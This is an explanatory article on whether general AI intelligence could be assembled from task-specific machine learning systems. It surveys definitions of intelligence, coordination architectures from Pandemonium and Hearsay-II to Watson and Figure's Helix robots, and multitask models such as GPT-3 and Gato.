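# Combining task-specific machine learning systems into general intelligence

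## What does it mean to build general intelligence out of task-specific programs?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Definitions differ, and researchers also disagree about how it might be built. Some look for a single trained system that handles everything. Others expect general intelligence to come from combining many specialists, which are systems trained or built for one kind of task, such as a chess engine, a speech recogniser or a translation program. On this view, enough specialists, joined to databases, search procedures and other software, would form a composite system with general intelligence, even though none of its components had it.

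The view has several sources. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces one strand to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whose 1986 book *The Society of Mind* described the mind as a wide collection of special-purpose programs. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats general capability as emerging from a system of models, tools, memory, agents and human oversight, so no single model has to achieve it alone. Two related views are Eric Drexler's model of AI as a set of services and "patchwork AGI", the idea that general ability will appear first in a network of agents.

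### Machine learning and the single task

Most task-specific programs today are made with machine learning. Instead of writing out the steps of a task, engineers choose an objective (a number that measures the program's performance), collect data such as labelled photographs or recorded games, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal settings until the number improves. The result is a trained model. The Imperial College London teaching page *Definitions of Machine Learning* gives the standard definition, from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at the tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with E.

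Engineers start with a task and choose the data and objective to suit it. An engineer who wants a program to spot tumours collects scans and rewards only correct diagnoses. Reading invoices requires different data and a different objective, so engineers would naturally build a separate system for it.

Task-specific systems can be severely narrow. Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. He argues that training favors any shortcut that raises the score. For example, a machine can become good at chess without the planning, memory and study that people need.

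However, T in Mitchell's definition is a class of tasks, and an engineer can choose a very wide one. Predicting the next piece of any text is a single objective, and training on it has produced general models, such as large language models, which handle many kinds of task.

Complaints that learning alone leaves something out are older than these models. Langley (1997), in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, told an AI conference that machine learning research had narrowed to classifying examples and learning simple reactions, partly because a public repository of datasets made classification experiments very easy to run and companies interested in data mining rewarded the work. AI's original aim had been a complete agent that perceives, plans, acts and communicates, but researchers had divided that aim among separate communities, and each had drifted away from it. Langley wanted research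 organised around limited settings, such as mobile robots, that force the pieces to work together. This argument about how to run a field gives good reason to think that a classifier is not a complete agent, but it doesn't show that the assembled pieces would be general.

*Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020) attributes a stronger position to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus: machine learning cannot be the sole basis of autonomous systems that behave intelligently in complex environments. The paper proposes starting from agent programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Such a program repeatedly updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, selects plans that serve its goals, and carries out a step. Learned components could supply some of the behaviour, while programmers would write the supervisory parts, since people can understand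 and verify a written plan more easily than a learned one. This is a viewpoint paper that relies on argument and earlier systems. Current practice often reverses the proposed roles, with a learned general model supervising hand-written programs that do narrow jobs.

### Three claims

The assembly view runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Learned systems are task-specific.
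2. Joined together, they do things that no component can do alone.
3. Enough joining yields general intelligence.

Sources from 2026 disagree about whether learned systems are task-specific. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes AI as almost always narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a category for software that performs a variety of tasks, called general-purpose AI. This category includes models that predict protein structure, because researchers can adapt them to predict how proteins interact or where small molecules bind. Whether such a model is task-specific depends on how finely one divides up tasks.

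Joining systems could be worthwhile even if no learned system were narrow. A general model that can write an essay on tax law may still make mistakes in long division, and a calculator would help it. Joining systems can also be useful without producing general intelligence. The robots in a car factory together build a car, which none of them could do alone, but the factory does nothing else. General intelligence could also come from joining programs that were already fairly general, in which case the assembly view would be right that it can be built by joining programs but wrong that those programs would be task-specific.

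### Four ways of joining programs

Task-specific programs can be joined in several quite different ways. Suppose an analyst asks for a short report on whether a company's debts have grown faster than its sales over five years. A coordinator splits up the task and assigns the pieces to other programs. A search program finds the company's accounts, a document parser turns the pages into tables of figures, and a calculator does the arithmetic. The coordinator then merges the results into a report. If debts rose from $400 million to $520 million and sales from $1,000 million to $1,150 million, the report answers yes, because debts grew by 30% and sales by 15%.

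Components can work side by side on the same input. Two parsers of different design might read the same set of accounts, and a short program would flag any figure on which they differ. This is one meaning of "parallel", a term that causes confusion because it can refer either to different programs running at once, each contributing something the others lack, or to many copies of one program running at once. *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, similarly distinguishes "sectioning", in which a system splits a job into independent pieces and works on them simultaneously, from "voting", in which it runs the same job several times and compares the outputs. Five copies of one parser could each read a different year of accounts, which saves time, or all read the same year and vote on each figure, which guards against chance errors. Neither arrangement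 adds an ability that the parser lacks, so five copies of a parser that cannot read footnotes still cannot read them.

In a chain, each component's output becomes the next one's input. The searcher passes documents to the parser, the parser passes figures to the calculator, and the coordinator writes up the result. Each step is easier than the whole job, and Anthropic recommends the pattern for tasks that divide cleanly into fixed steps. The designer can also put a checker between two steps to test whether a proposed answer is right. For example, assets on a balance sheet must equal liabilities plus equity. If the parser's figures do not balance, the chain can stop before the calculator computes a percentage from a misread digit.

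A router classifies each document and sends it to the appropriate specialist, so scanned pages go to a parser that reads images and spreadsheets go to one that reads cells. Most specialists go unused for any given document. Anthropic describes the same pattern in customer service, where refund requests and technical questions go to different processes, and as a way to save money by sending easy questions to a small, cheap model. Routing depends on distinct categories and a router that can tell them apart, because a scanned page sent to the spreadsheet parser produces useless output, however good both parsers are.

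Finally, one component can call another as a tool. The coordinator is typically a general model. It begins the report, reaches the sentence that needs a growth rate, sends two numbers to the calculator, reads the result and carries on writing. If it finds that the 2023 accounts are missing, it calls the searcher again. The main difference from a chain is that nobody has to fix the order of steps in advance. Anthropic uses the word "workflow" for systems that follow a path laid down in code and "agent" for those in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use. Agents suit jobs whose steps nobody can predict, but they cost more to run, and their errors can compound. Anthropic generally advises adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves results, based on its work with dozens of teams of developers rather than on controlled comparisons.

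Real systems mix the four. In any of them, the joined programs do more than their components in a weak sense. This is almost impossible to dispute, because the searcher cannot divide and the calculator cannot find a document, yet the analyst gets a report. A much stronger claim is that the composite system beats the best single system given the same amount of computation, and the example gives no evidence for this. Systems also differ in where the plan comes from. In the chain, a programmer worked out that the question called for accounts, then figures, then percentages. When a model calls tools, it has to produce the plan itself.

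### What would count as general intelligence

Testing the claim that combining enough task-specific programs produces general intelligence requires a definition of general intelligence. Three definitions matter here because a system built this way can meet one but not another.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn this into a formula:

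$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be a game, a puzzle or any other setting that a computer could describe and that gives rewards. E is the set of all such environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth, so simple environments dominate the sum. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since K is not computable, so the formula is used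 to compare kinds of machine and sets no pass mark.

The formula does not restrict what happens inside the agent, so an assembly with one input and one output counts as a single agent. If a perfect router always picks whichever of Deep Blue and the crude table-keeper does better in the current environment, the pair scores at least as high as either alone. A real router would lose some reward while identifying the environment. Even so, engineers can add breadth in this sense piece by piece.

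Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a program skill by building in the answer or by supplying so much training data that it has seen nearly every case. The program then performs well, but the intelligence belongs to the people who made it. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills across some range of tasks, allowing for how far those tasks differ from what it has met before. By this definition, the financial-report system should be judged by how it handles accounts in a format that none of its parsers can read, rather than by how many specialists it already has. The system shows some intelligence if the coordinator studies three examples and writes a new parser itself, but none if an engineer writes the parser, even though the system gains a skill in both cases.

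A third approach is to list what people can do and test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and speed, and weights them equally. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The tests come from research on people, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rightly points out that a standard procedure makes a test repeatable but doesn't prove that it measures the same thing in a machine.

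One of the memory tests resembles the analyst's work. The system must format a balance sheet to match a new standard discussed earlier in the week. A composite system with a searchable store of past conversations would look up the discussion and format the sheet correctly, but Hendrycks and colleagues would object that it had looked up the standard instead of learning it. They describe search tools and very long inputs as "capability contortions", workarounds that use one strength to hide the lack of another. They suggest that long-term memory might itself be a module that keeps adjusting the model as experience comes in, so a composite system with the right memory module could still pass.

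*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view of borrowed abilities. It argues that testing a tool-using model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. On this account, intelligence belongs to the individual and the tools together. The disagreement matters a great deal for assembled systems, because they consist almost entirely of components that rely on one another's abilities.

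The three definitions can also give conflicting verdicts on the same machine. Take a large stock of specialists that no longer learn, a good router, and the crude table-keeper as a fallback for anything the router does not recognise. By Legg and Hutter's measure, this system should outscore each of its parts, and adding specialists would raise the score further. By Chollet's, combining them adds hardly any intelligence, because engineers supplied every skill in advance and the fallback needs a great deal of experience to learn anything new. On the checklist, the system might master nine abilities and score 90%, with zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues consider exactly this profile and compare it to amnesia, which is why they want the ten separate results reported along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) would also change how the total is calculated,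 because it takes general intelligence to mean being adequate in every domain at once. Under a geometric mean, for example, a single zero makes the total zero even if the other nine scores are perfect. Conversely, a system that could learn any new task from a handful of examples, but started out knowing nothing, would do extremely well by Chollet's definition and fail the checklist's general-knowledge questions until somebody taught it the answers.

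## How can separate programs running at the same time act as one system?

To act as one system, programs that run side by side need a common format, so that one can use what another produces, and a rule for deciding which output to use when they conflict. For the analyst's financial report, a programmer could settle both in advance by having the parser produce tables of numbers and stopping the calculation if a balance check fails. Speech, vision and movement are harder because many components have something relevant to contribute, most of them are partly wrong, and nobody can write down the right order of steps beforehand. Researchers have tried several solutions since the 1950s, and each fails in a different way.

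### Picking the strongest report

Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, proposed one of the earliest designs. The name comes from his picture of a crowd of demons, which shout louder the surer they are. Each demon is a small program that outputs a number. In the version for reading letters, a row of detectors looks for simple features, such as a vertical stroke or a curve. Above them sits one program per letter, which multiplies each detector's report by a weight and adds up the results:

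$$s_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, d_i$$

Here d is the strength of detector i's report, w is that detector's weight for letter j, and s is the letter's total. A final program picks the letter with the highest total.

Suppose three detectors respond to a vertical stroke, a closed loop and a diagonal leg. Their weights are 1, 1 and −1 for the letter P, and 0.7, 0.7 and 1 for R. A printed P with a small smudge produces reports of 1, 1 and 0.2, so P scores 1.8, R scores 1.6, and P wins. If the smudge were a real leg and the third detector reported 0.9, R would win 2.3 to 1.1.

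The detectors all work at once and need no information about each other. Selfridge argued that it is often easier to handle data in parallel, and easier to modify "an assembly of quasi-independent modules" than a machine whose parts all interact. He also wanted the program to learn by adjusting its weights and replacing detectors that contributed little.

The rule works only if the totals are comparable. Doubling all of R's weights would raise its score for the smudged P to 3.2, and the program would misread the letter even though the image hadn't changed. Information also flows only upwards, so the rest of the word can't help identify a blurred letter that could be "n" or "m". According to Gizmodo's account of the model, neuroscientists now think that higher levels also send signals back down. Finally, the answer must come from a fixed list, which is practical for letters but not for sentences,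 because a designer can't write a program for every possible sentence.

### Posting partial answers on a blackboard

Hearsay-II, a speech system that Carnegie Mellon University developed between 1973 and 1976, took spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It built its answers from the partial results of separate components, which *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) calls knowledge sources. One divided the sound into segments, another proposed syllables, and others proposed words or checked grammar.

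The knowledge sources communicated only through a shared database, the blackboard, which had levels for segments, syllables, words and phrases. Every entry was a hypothesis with a label, a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Each knowledge source had an action and a condition that triggered it. For example, the appearance of a new syllable triggered the knowledge source that proposed words. Many actions were usually waiting at once, so a scheduler estimated how useful each would be and ran the one with the highest priority. Although the knowledge sources were independent in design, they took turns running on a single computer.

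One of the test questions was "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The word "any" reached the final answer as follows:

1. A first pass over the sound proposed 90 words. Four of the six correct words were among them, but "any" was not.
2. The grammar component started from "are", at the beginning of the question, and predicted 292 words that could come next. A second component compared these with the sound and rejected 277. "Any" survived with a rating of 65, well behind "Reddy", the surname of one of the system's designers, with 85.
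3. The scheduler left both words for the moment and turned to the end of the question, where "and Feldman" had a rating of 90. Working backwards, the components added "Feigenbaum" and then "by".
4. The grammar component predicted ten words that could come before "by". One was "any", which was already on the blackboard with a suitable time span. The component that joins words to phrases attached it, found that "are any" ended in the same word, and merged the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85.
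5. The system tried to extend rivals such as "are Reddy cited by", found nothing better, and stopped.

The system chose "Any" over "Reddy", which matched the sound better, because "Any" fitted what came after it. A system that worked strictly from left to right could easily have gone wrong at the second word. In one experiment, such a system got 53% of sentences wrong, compared with 33% for the version that could start anywhere. In another, the error rate was 29% when the scheduler chose actions by priority and 48% when every waiting action ran in turn. Choosing by priority also took less than half the processing time.

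The common format made it easy to swap components. The first complete set, in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September the team had replaced it with a substantially different set, which misinterpreted 9% of sentences with the full vocabulary. The final test used only 23 sentences from one speaker, however. The format also suited communication between components much better than work inside them. For instance, the word recogniser needed its own networks of possible pronunciations. The team's attempts to put such internal steps on the blackboard too either failed completely or made the system intolerably slow.

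Ratings of single words were also unreliable. A correct word ranked on average only between fourth and fifth among its 20 or so competitors, so the scheduler had to wait for sequences of words. Hearsay-II combined ratings from different components by improvised rules. HWIM, a rival system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, instead measured how each component performed on test data and used Bayes' theorem to put all the ratings on one scale.

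A third system, HARPY, did better than both with hardly any coordination at run time. Its designers, also at Carnegie Mellon, compiled the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together into a single network of 15,000 nodes. This took 13 hours, but a simple search could then find the path that best matched the sound. HARPY misinterpreted 5% of sentences and used about a third as much computation as Hearsay-II. Erman and colleagues attribute this to a wider search, better rules for the joins between words, and more debugging. Only the wider search comes from the single network. They expected HARPY's design to work less well on tasks that needed more varied knowledge. Speech recognition has still largely followed HARPY, first with statistical networks and later with single trained neural networks. Blackboards remained useful where no one could compile the knowledge in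 advance, and a shared database now does the same job for a team of 1,000 AI agents.

### Overriding the layer below

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks did without a shared database. In most mobile robots of the early 1980s, sensors fed a model of the world, a planner used the model to make a plan, and motors carried it out. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready (Gat, 1998, *On Three-Layer Architectures*).

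Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, proposed building a complete but very simple control system first and then adding layers. In his robot, all the layers ran continuously. The lowest layer only avoided collisions. It treated every object the sonar detected as a repulsive force, added the forces, and moved the robot away if the total was large. The second layer made the robot wander by choosing a new heading about every ten seconds. The third looked for open corridors and steered along them.

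A higher layer takes control by interfering with a lower layer's signals. A message on a wire from the higher layer can replace a lower module's normal input for a fixed period, which Brooks calls suppression, or block a module's output, which he calls inhibition. For example, the wandering layer computes a heading that already allows for nearby obstacles, and this heading suppresses the lowest layer's command to turn. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the lower layer takes over again when the period ends, so the robot still avoids walls after a fault in the higher layer. The modules have no shared memory or central control. Each input holds only the latest message, so earlier ones are often lost before the module reads them.

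This arrangement can produce useful behaviour without any module representing the whole situation. A sonar error could place the robot's goal on the far side of a wall. The robot would then drive forward until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, and the avoidance module would stop issuing headings. A separate module, which monitored only whether the robot was idle, started a new search for a corridor after a few seconds, and the robot left the wall. Brooks reports that his robot ran for some hours without a collision, though he adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

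The design proved hard to extend. The most ambitious robot built this way, Herbert, was meant to fetch soda cans from offices, but Gat found no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. Gat quotes Hartley, a researcher who had tried the method and found that higher layers acted directly on the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force a redesign of the entire controller. Hartley also found that a low-level reaction should sometimes override a high-level goal, which the fixed ranking did not allow.

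Gat's own robots, Tooth and Rocky III, collected small objects reliably over dozens of trials. Their higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overwriting their results. Gat had a stake in this comparison and admits that Herbert's task was much harder, so Hartley's account of why overwriting fails is better evidence than Herbert's record.

Around 1990, at least three research groups independently arrived at a compromise with three parts. A fast controller links sensors to motors and keeps almost no memory. A slow planner makes predictions. Between them, a sequencer keeps a record of what has happened and chooses which of the controller's routines to run. The three parts run as separate processes, so the robot can keep moving while the planner works. The controller can sometimes fail, but it must detect when it has, so that the sequencer can try something else.

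### Competing for control

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky calls the mind's special-purpose programs agents, though they are far simpler than today's AI agents. In his best-known example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and these switch on simpler ones. Builder contains no knowledge of how to grasp anything. Minsky's agents need very little common format, because one can turn on another without any information about how it works.

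Minsky also proposed that if the agents below a larger agent keep disagreeing, the larger agent loses strength against its own rivals. For example, a child who cannot settle whether to build something or knock it down may stop playing and go to eat. This rule avoids the need for a judge at every level, but he did not specify how to measure strength or how long a conflict must last. The book, a collection of short essays about how a mind might work, does not describe a program that anyone could run and test.

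The psychologist Bernard Baars gave a more definite account of competition in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). His global workspace theory describes the human mind, though psychologists still dispute how far the mind consists of separate modules. In the theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for access to a workspace that admits only one coherent item at a time, unlike a blackboard, which can hold hundreds of rival hypotheses at once. The workspace broadcasts the winning item to all the other processes, which helps when nobody can say in advance which of them will need it. The smell of smoke, for example, might matter to the processes that control walking, remember where the exits are, or produce speech.

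Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, turned the theory into software. His program IDA was designed to do the work of the US Navy staff who assign sailors to new posts, including negotiating with them by email. Its successor, LIDA, added learning. In each of its repeated cycles, LIDA first uses its memories to interpret sensor input. Small programs called attention codelets then look for content such as a threat or a change, and group what they find into coalitions. LIDA broadcasts the content of the coalition with the highest activation. Every kind of memory can learn from the broadcast, which also calls up possible actions. A separate step then selects one of these actions.

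This architecture needs a shared representation that every component can read, and a measure of activation that is comparable across different kinds of content. If the codelet for threats produces slightly inflated activation values, threats will crowd out everything else, just as doubled weights made R beat P in Pandemonium. The workspace also makes the system partly serial, because only one result at a time can reach all the specialists, however many run in parallel.

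### Learning how far to trust each component

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, was the first famous system to learn from data how much weight to give each component's output. David Ferrucci's team at IBM described its design, DeepQA, in *Building Watson* (2010). Several search methods first produced candidate answers, and the top 250 included the correct one for about 85% of questions. A quick filter then passed on about 100 candidates, and Watson looked for further evidence about each. More than 50 kinds of scorer rated the candidates in parallel.

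One of the team's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". A search returns the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scorer counts the words shared by the clue and the sentence, giving more weight to rare ones. Another measures the longest stretch that matches, such as the date. Both rate the sentence as relevant, but neither distinguishes Ford from Nixon as the answer. A third scorer compares the grammatical and logical structure of the clue and the sentence, and it ranks Nixon higher because the clue describes the person who received the pardon.

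The scorers could use any method that returned a number, on any scale, because training would adjust for the differences. Watson merged candidates that named the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", so that the evidence for one answer would not be divided between its names. A model trained on old questions with known answers then combined each candidate's scores into a single confidence, which also determined whether Watson pressed the buzzer. This is similar to Pandemonium's weighted sum, but the weights came from measured results and could differ between types of question.

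Watson's scorers ran independently of one another, so the work was easy to divide among machines. A single processor needed about two hours to answer a question, while about 2,500 processor cores needed three to five seconds. Watson won the televised match with $77,147, and its opponents finished with $24,000 and $21,600.

Merging could not recover an answer that the search had missed, so even with perfect scorers, Watson could not have answered around 15% of questions correctly. The learned weights also reflected what usually worked on the show. Categories on *Jeopardy!* are often loose or playful, so the trained system did not rely on them heavily. In the final round of the first game, Watson answered "Toronto" under the category "U.S. Cities". Its confidence in the answer was low, but the final round requires every contestant to respond.

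### Running a slow network and a fast network together

Some of today's humanoid robots give the most literal example of separate programs running at the same time. A robot in a kitchen has to understand a request such as "pick up the desert item", which calls for a large model trained on text and images. It also has to correct the position of its fingers many times a second, and a large model is too slow for that. Figure's *Helix*, an announcement from the American robot company Figure in February 2025, describes a system that splits the work between two neural networks:

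| | Slow network | Fast network |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Interprets camera images and language | Moves the upper body |
| Size | 7 billion parameters | 80 million parameters |
| Updates per second | 7 to 9 | 200 |

The two networks run as separate processes on separate graphics chips. The slow one keeps overwriting a list of numbers in shared memory that encodes what the robot should be doing. The fast one reads the latest list along with its own, newer camera images. It never waits for an update from the slow network, so it makes between 22 and 29 movements for each one. In the desert example, the slow network connects the phrase to a toy cactus and the fast network controls the grasp.

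The split resembles the one in the robots that Gat described, but here training produced the common format. Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of recorded robot operation. Training used errors in movement to adjust the fast network and, through the shared list, the slow one, so the list came to hold whatever helped the movements succeed without anyone having to define its contents. Other programs probably can't interpret the numbers in the list, so replacing the slow network would require retraining at least part of the system. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, a new knowledge source only had to follow the rules of the blackboard.

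The networks in Helix also don't have to compete for control, because the fast one always controls the motors and the slow one only influences it. The main danger is delay, because the shared list describes the scene as it was slightly earlier. Figure built the same delay into training, so the fast network learned to act on old instructions and new images together. *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is also basically divided into a vision-language module and a module that generates movements.

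Figure added a third network in January 2026, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. The network has 10 million parameters, handles balance and contact, and issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. It replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code and was trained in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of human movement. The middle network now controls the legs as well as the upper body, and takes input from touch sensors and palm cameras. Figure criticises the older practice of switching between separate controllers for walking and handling objects, because lifting something changes the robot's balance and stepping forward changes its reach. A robot that alternates between walking and handling therefore has to keep stopping to steady itself.

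Figure divides control among programs that run at different speeds, but it combines skills that engineers used to keep separate. In its demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. This single run shows that the combination can work, but does not establish how reliable it is.

There are better figures for a later version, Helix 2.5. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Figure tested it on tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels in 30 homes that had supplied none of its training data. It completed 56% of the tasks in full, against 8% for an otherwise identical system that lacked the new pretraining, much of which used recordings of human activity. The gap therefore measures the value of the pretraining data, but does not show how much the division into fast and slow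 networks contributes.

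## Is machine learning still limited to one task at a time?

Until about 2019, a trained model generally did one kind of task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described the systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Translation and image captioning each had their own datasets and models. Researchers often used one design for many video games but trained a separate set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for each game, as *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) pointed out.

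Radford and colleagues suspected that this practice was a major reason models failed on inputs that differed slightly from their training data. Attempts to train one language system on several tasks together had been small, and the two most ambitious covered 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective.

### Why networks forgot old tasks

A network could not simply learn its tasks one after another. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, training changes whichever weights improve its performance on B, including those that A depends on. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated it with pictures of handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every picture in a different fixed pattern, so the network had to learn to read the digits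 again. Once the network moved on to a second pattern, its performance on the first kept getting worse as training continued.

The same happened when a game-playing agent learned ten Atari games in turn. The researchers scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training, the agent never learned to play more than one game, so its total stayed below 1.

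A network does not forget if its training mixes examples from all the tasks, since each adjustment then has to suit all of them. For tasks that arrive in sequence, however, this means storing the old data and replaying it, and the store grows with the number of tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a penalty for changing the weights that mattered to the old task:

$$\text{total} = E_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

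The goal of training is to minimize this total. E_new is the error on the new task, w_i is a weight, and w_i^old is its value after task A. F_i estimates how much performance on A depends on that weight, and λ sets the importance of the old task. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights have F values of 100 and 1. Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the total, while moving the second by 0.1 adds only 0.005, so training mostly adjusts the second.

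With this penalty, the agent learned several games in turn, though it also had a component that recognised which game it was playing and a few game-specific settings. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title. The penalty again greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. They still describe forgetting as the main obstacle to learning tasks in sequence.

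### How one objective taught many tasks

Large language models largely avoid the problem by learning many tasks at once, from text in which people have already mixed them together. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that did. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

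Here s_i is the i-th token. Nobody has to label the text or name a task, but predicting some tokens well requires particular skills. On one web page in Radford and colleagues' training data, a man complains about the word "perfume" and says it sounds somewhat better in French. The next word is "parfum", which a model will predict better if it can translate. Similarly, arithmetic helps a model predict the answer to a worked sum, and summarising helps it predict the one-line summary at the end of a long article.

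Radford and colleagues also gave a more formal argument. One can write a translation exercise as a single text, with an instruction to translate into French, then an English sentence, then its French version. Ordinary translation training scores a model only on the French part, whereas next-token prediction scores it on the whole text. A model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would therefore also predict the French part as well as possible. The argument doesn't show that training will produce a model close to that optimum. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

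The model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and learned from about 8 million web documents. It scored 55 out of 100 on a test of answering questions about a passage. This matched or beat three of the four systems it was compared with, although GPT-2 had used none of the test's 127,000 training examples.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described a year later, had 175 billion weights and scored 81.5 on the same test, or 85.0 if the prompt included some worked examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) specified every task through the prompt alone, with an instruction and usually 10 to 100 examples, and left the weights unchanged. The prompt selects the task because it is part of the text the model has to continue. For example, if a prompt lists several English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and ends with "cheese", the most likely next word is "fromage",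 but it becomes "cheeses" if the words are followed by their plurals instead.

Examples helped on other tests too. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. With many examples, it matched or beat models that were trained specifically for the test and also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

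Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it saw in training. Under Chollet's definition, only learning a new task would show much intelligence. GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. This is hard to explain by memory of the word itself, but GPT-3 had certainly seen many other words defined and then used, so it may have recognised the task.

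### What Gato gained and lost by sharing

Gato, which DeepMind published in 2022, applied the same method to physical control and games. Reed and colleagues turned all the data into tokens: pieces of words, small squares of an image, button presses, and the joint movements of a robot arm, which they rounded to one of 1,024 levels. A single network with 1.2 billion weights learned 604 tasks. Whether it produced words, button presses or movements depended on the preceding tokens, which could include a demonstration of the task.

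Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. The experts were mostly specialist programs, and Gato learned to control things by imitating records of their behaviour. In a sense, this combined hundreds of specialists into one network that works without them.

To find out whether unrelated tasks help each other, the researchers held back four tasks and then taught them to smaller versions of Gato with different earlier training:

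| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole and balancing it | Training on everything worked best; text and images alone gave no benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Training on everything worked best, by a smaller margin; text and images alone made the model worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Training on similar 3D tasks was enough; text and images alone also helped |
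| Boxing on an Atari console | No benefit; a network with no earlier training seemed to do best |

The apple task probably gained from captioned photographs because its scenes look fairly natural, while Atari boxing looks unlike anything else in the data. Sharing therefore helped when tasks had something in common that the network could reuse.

Earlier training helped Gato a great deal in learning a new task with a real robot arm. Its training data had included the arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. After further training on about 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated ones, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A model trained only on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts.

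Sharing one network across tasks also hurt Gato's performance on Atari games. The researchers trained another network of the same size on Atari games alone, and it beat the average human at 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they suggested that a larger version would do better. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared design.

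Later results support the explanation based on size. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a robot model that covered 250 tasks and could outperform models trained on single tasks. It needed only three to six times as many weights as one of those models. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) found that training on robotics, games and computer use together gave better results than training on each area separately.

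*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a general model predicts the combined data as well as any model possibly could, it matches every specialist on that specialist's own task. A specialist that ignores a distinction irrelevant to its own task will do worse on any task where the distinction matters. For example, a model that learns to count coins while ignoring their dates will do worse at valuing them. Generality therefore need not reduce performance in principle, but Gato's Atari results show what can happen when a network is too small to come close to the ideal. Designers of mixture-of-experts models address this problem by using only part of a large network for each token.

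### General models in late 2026

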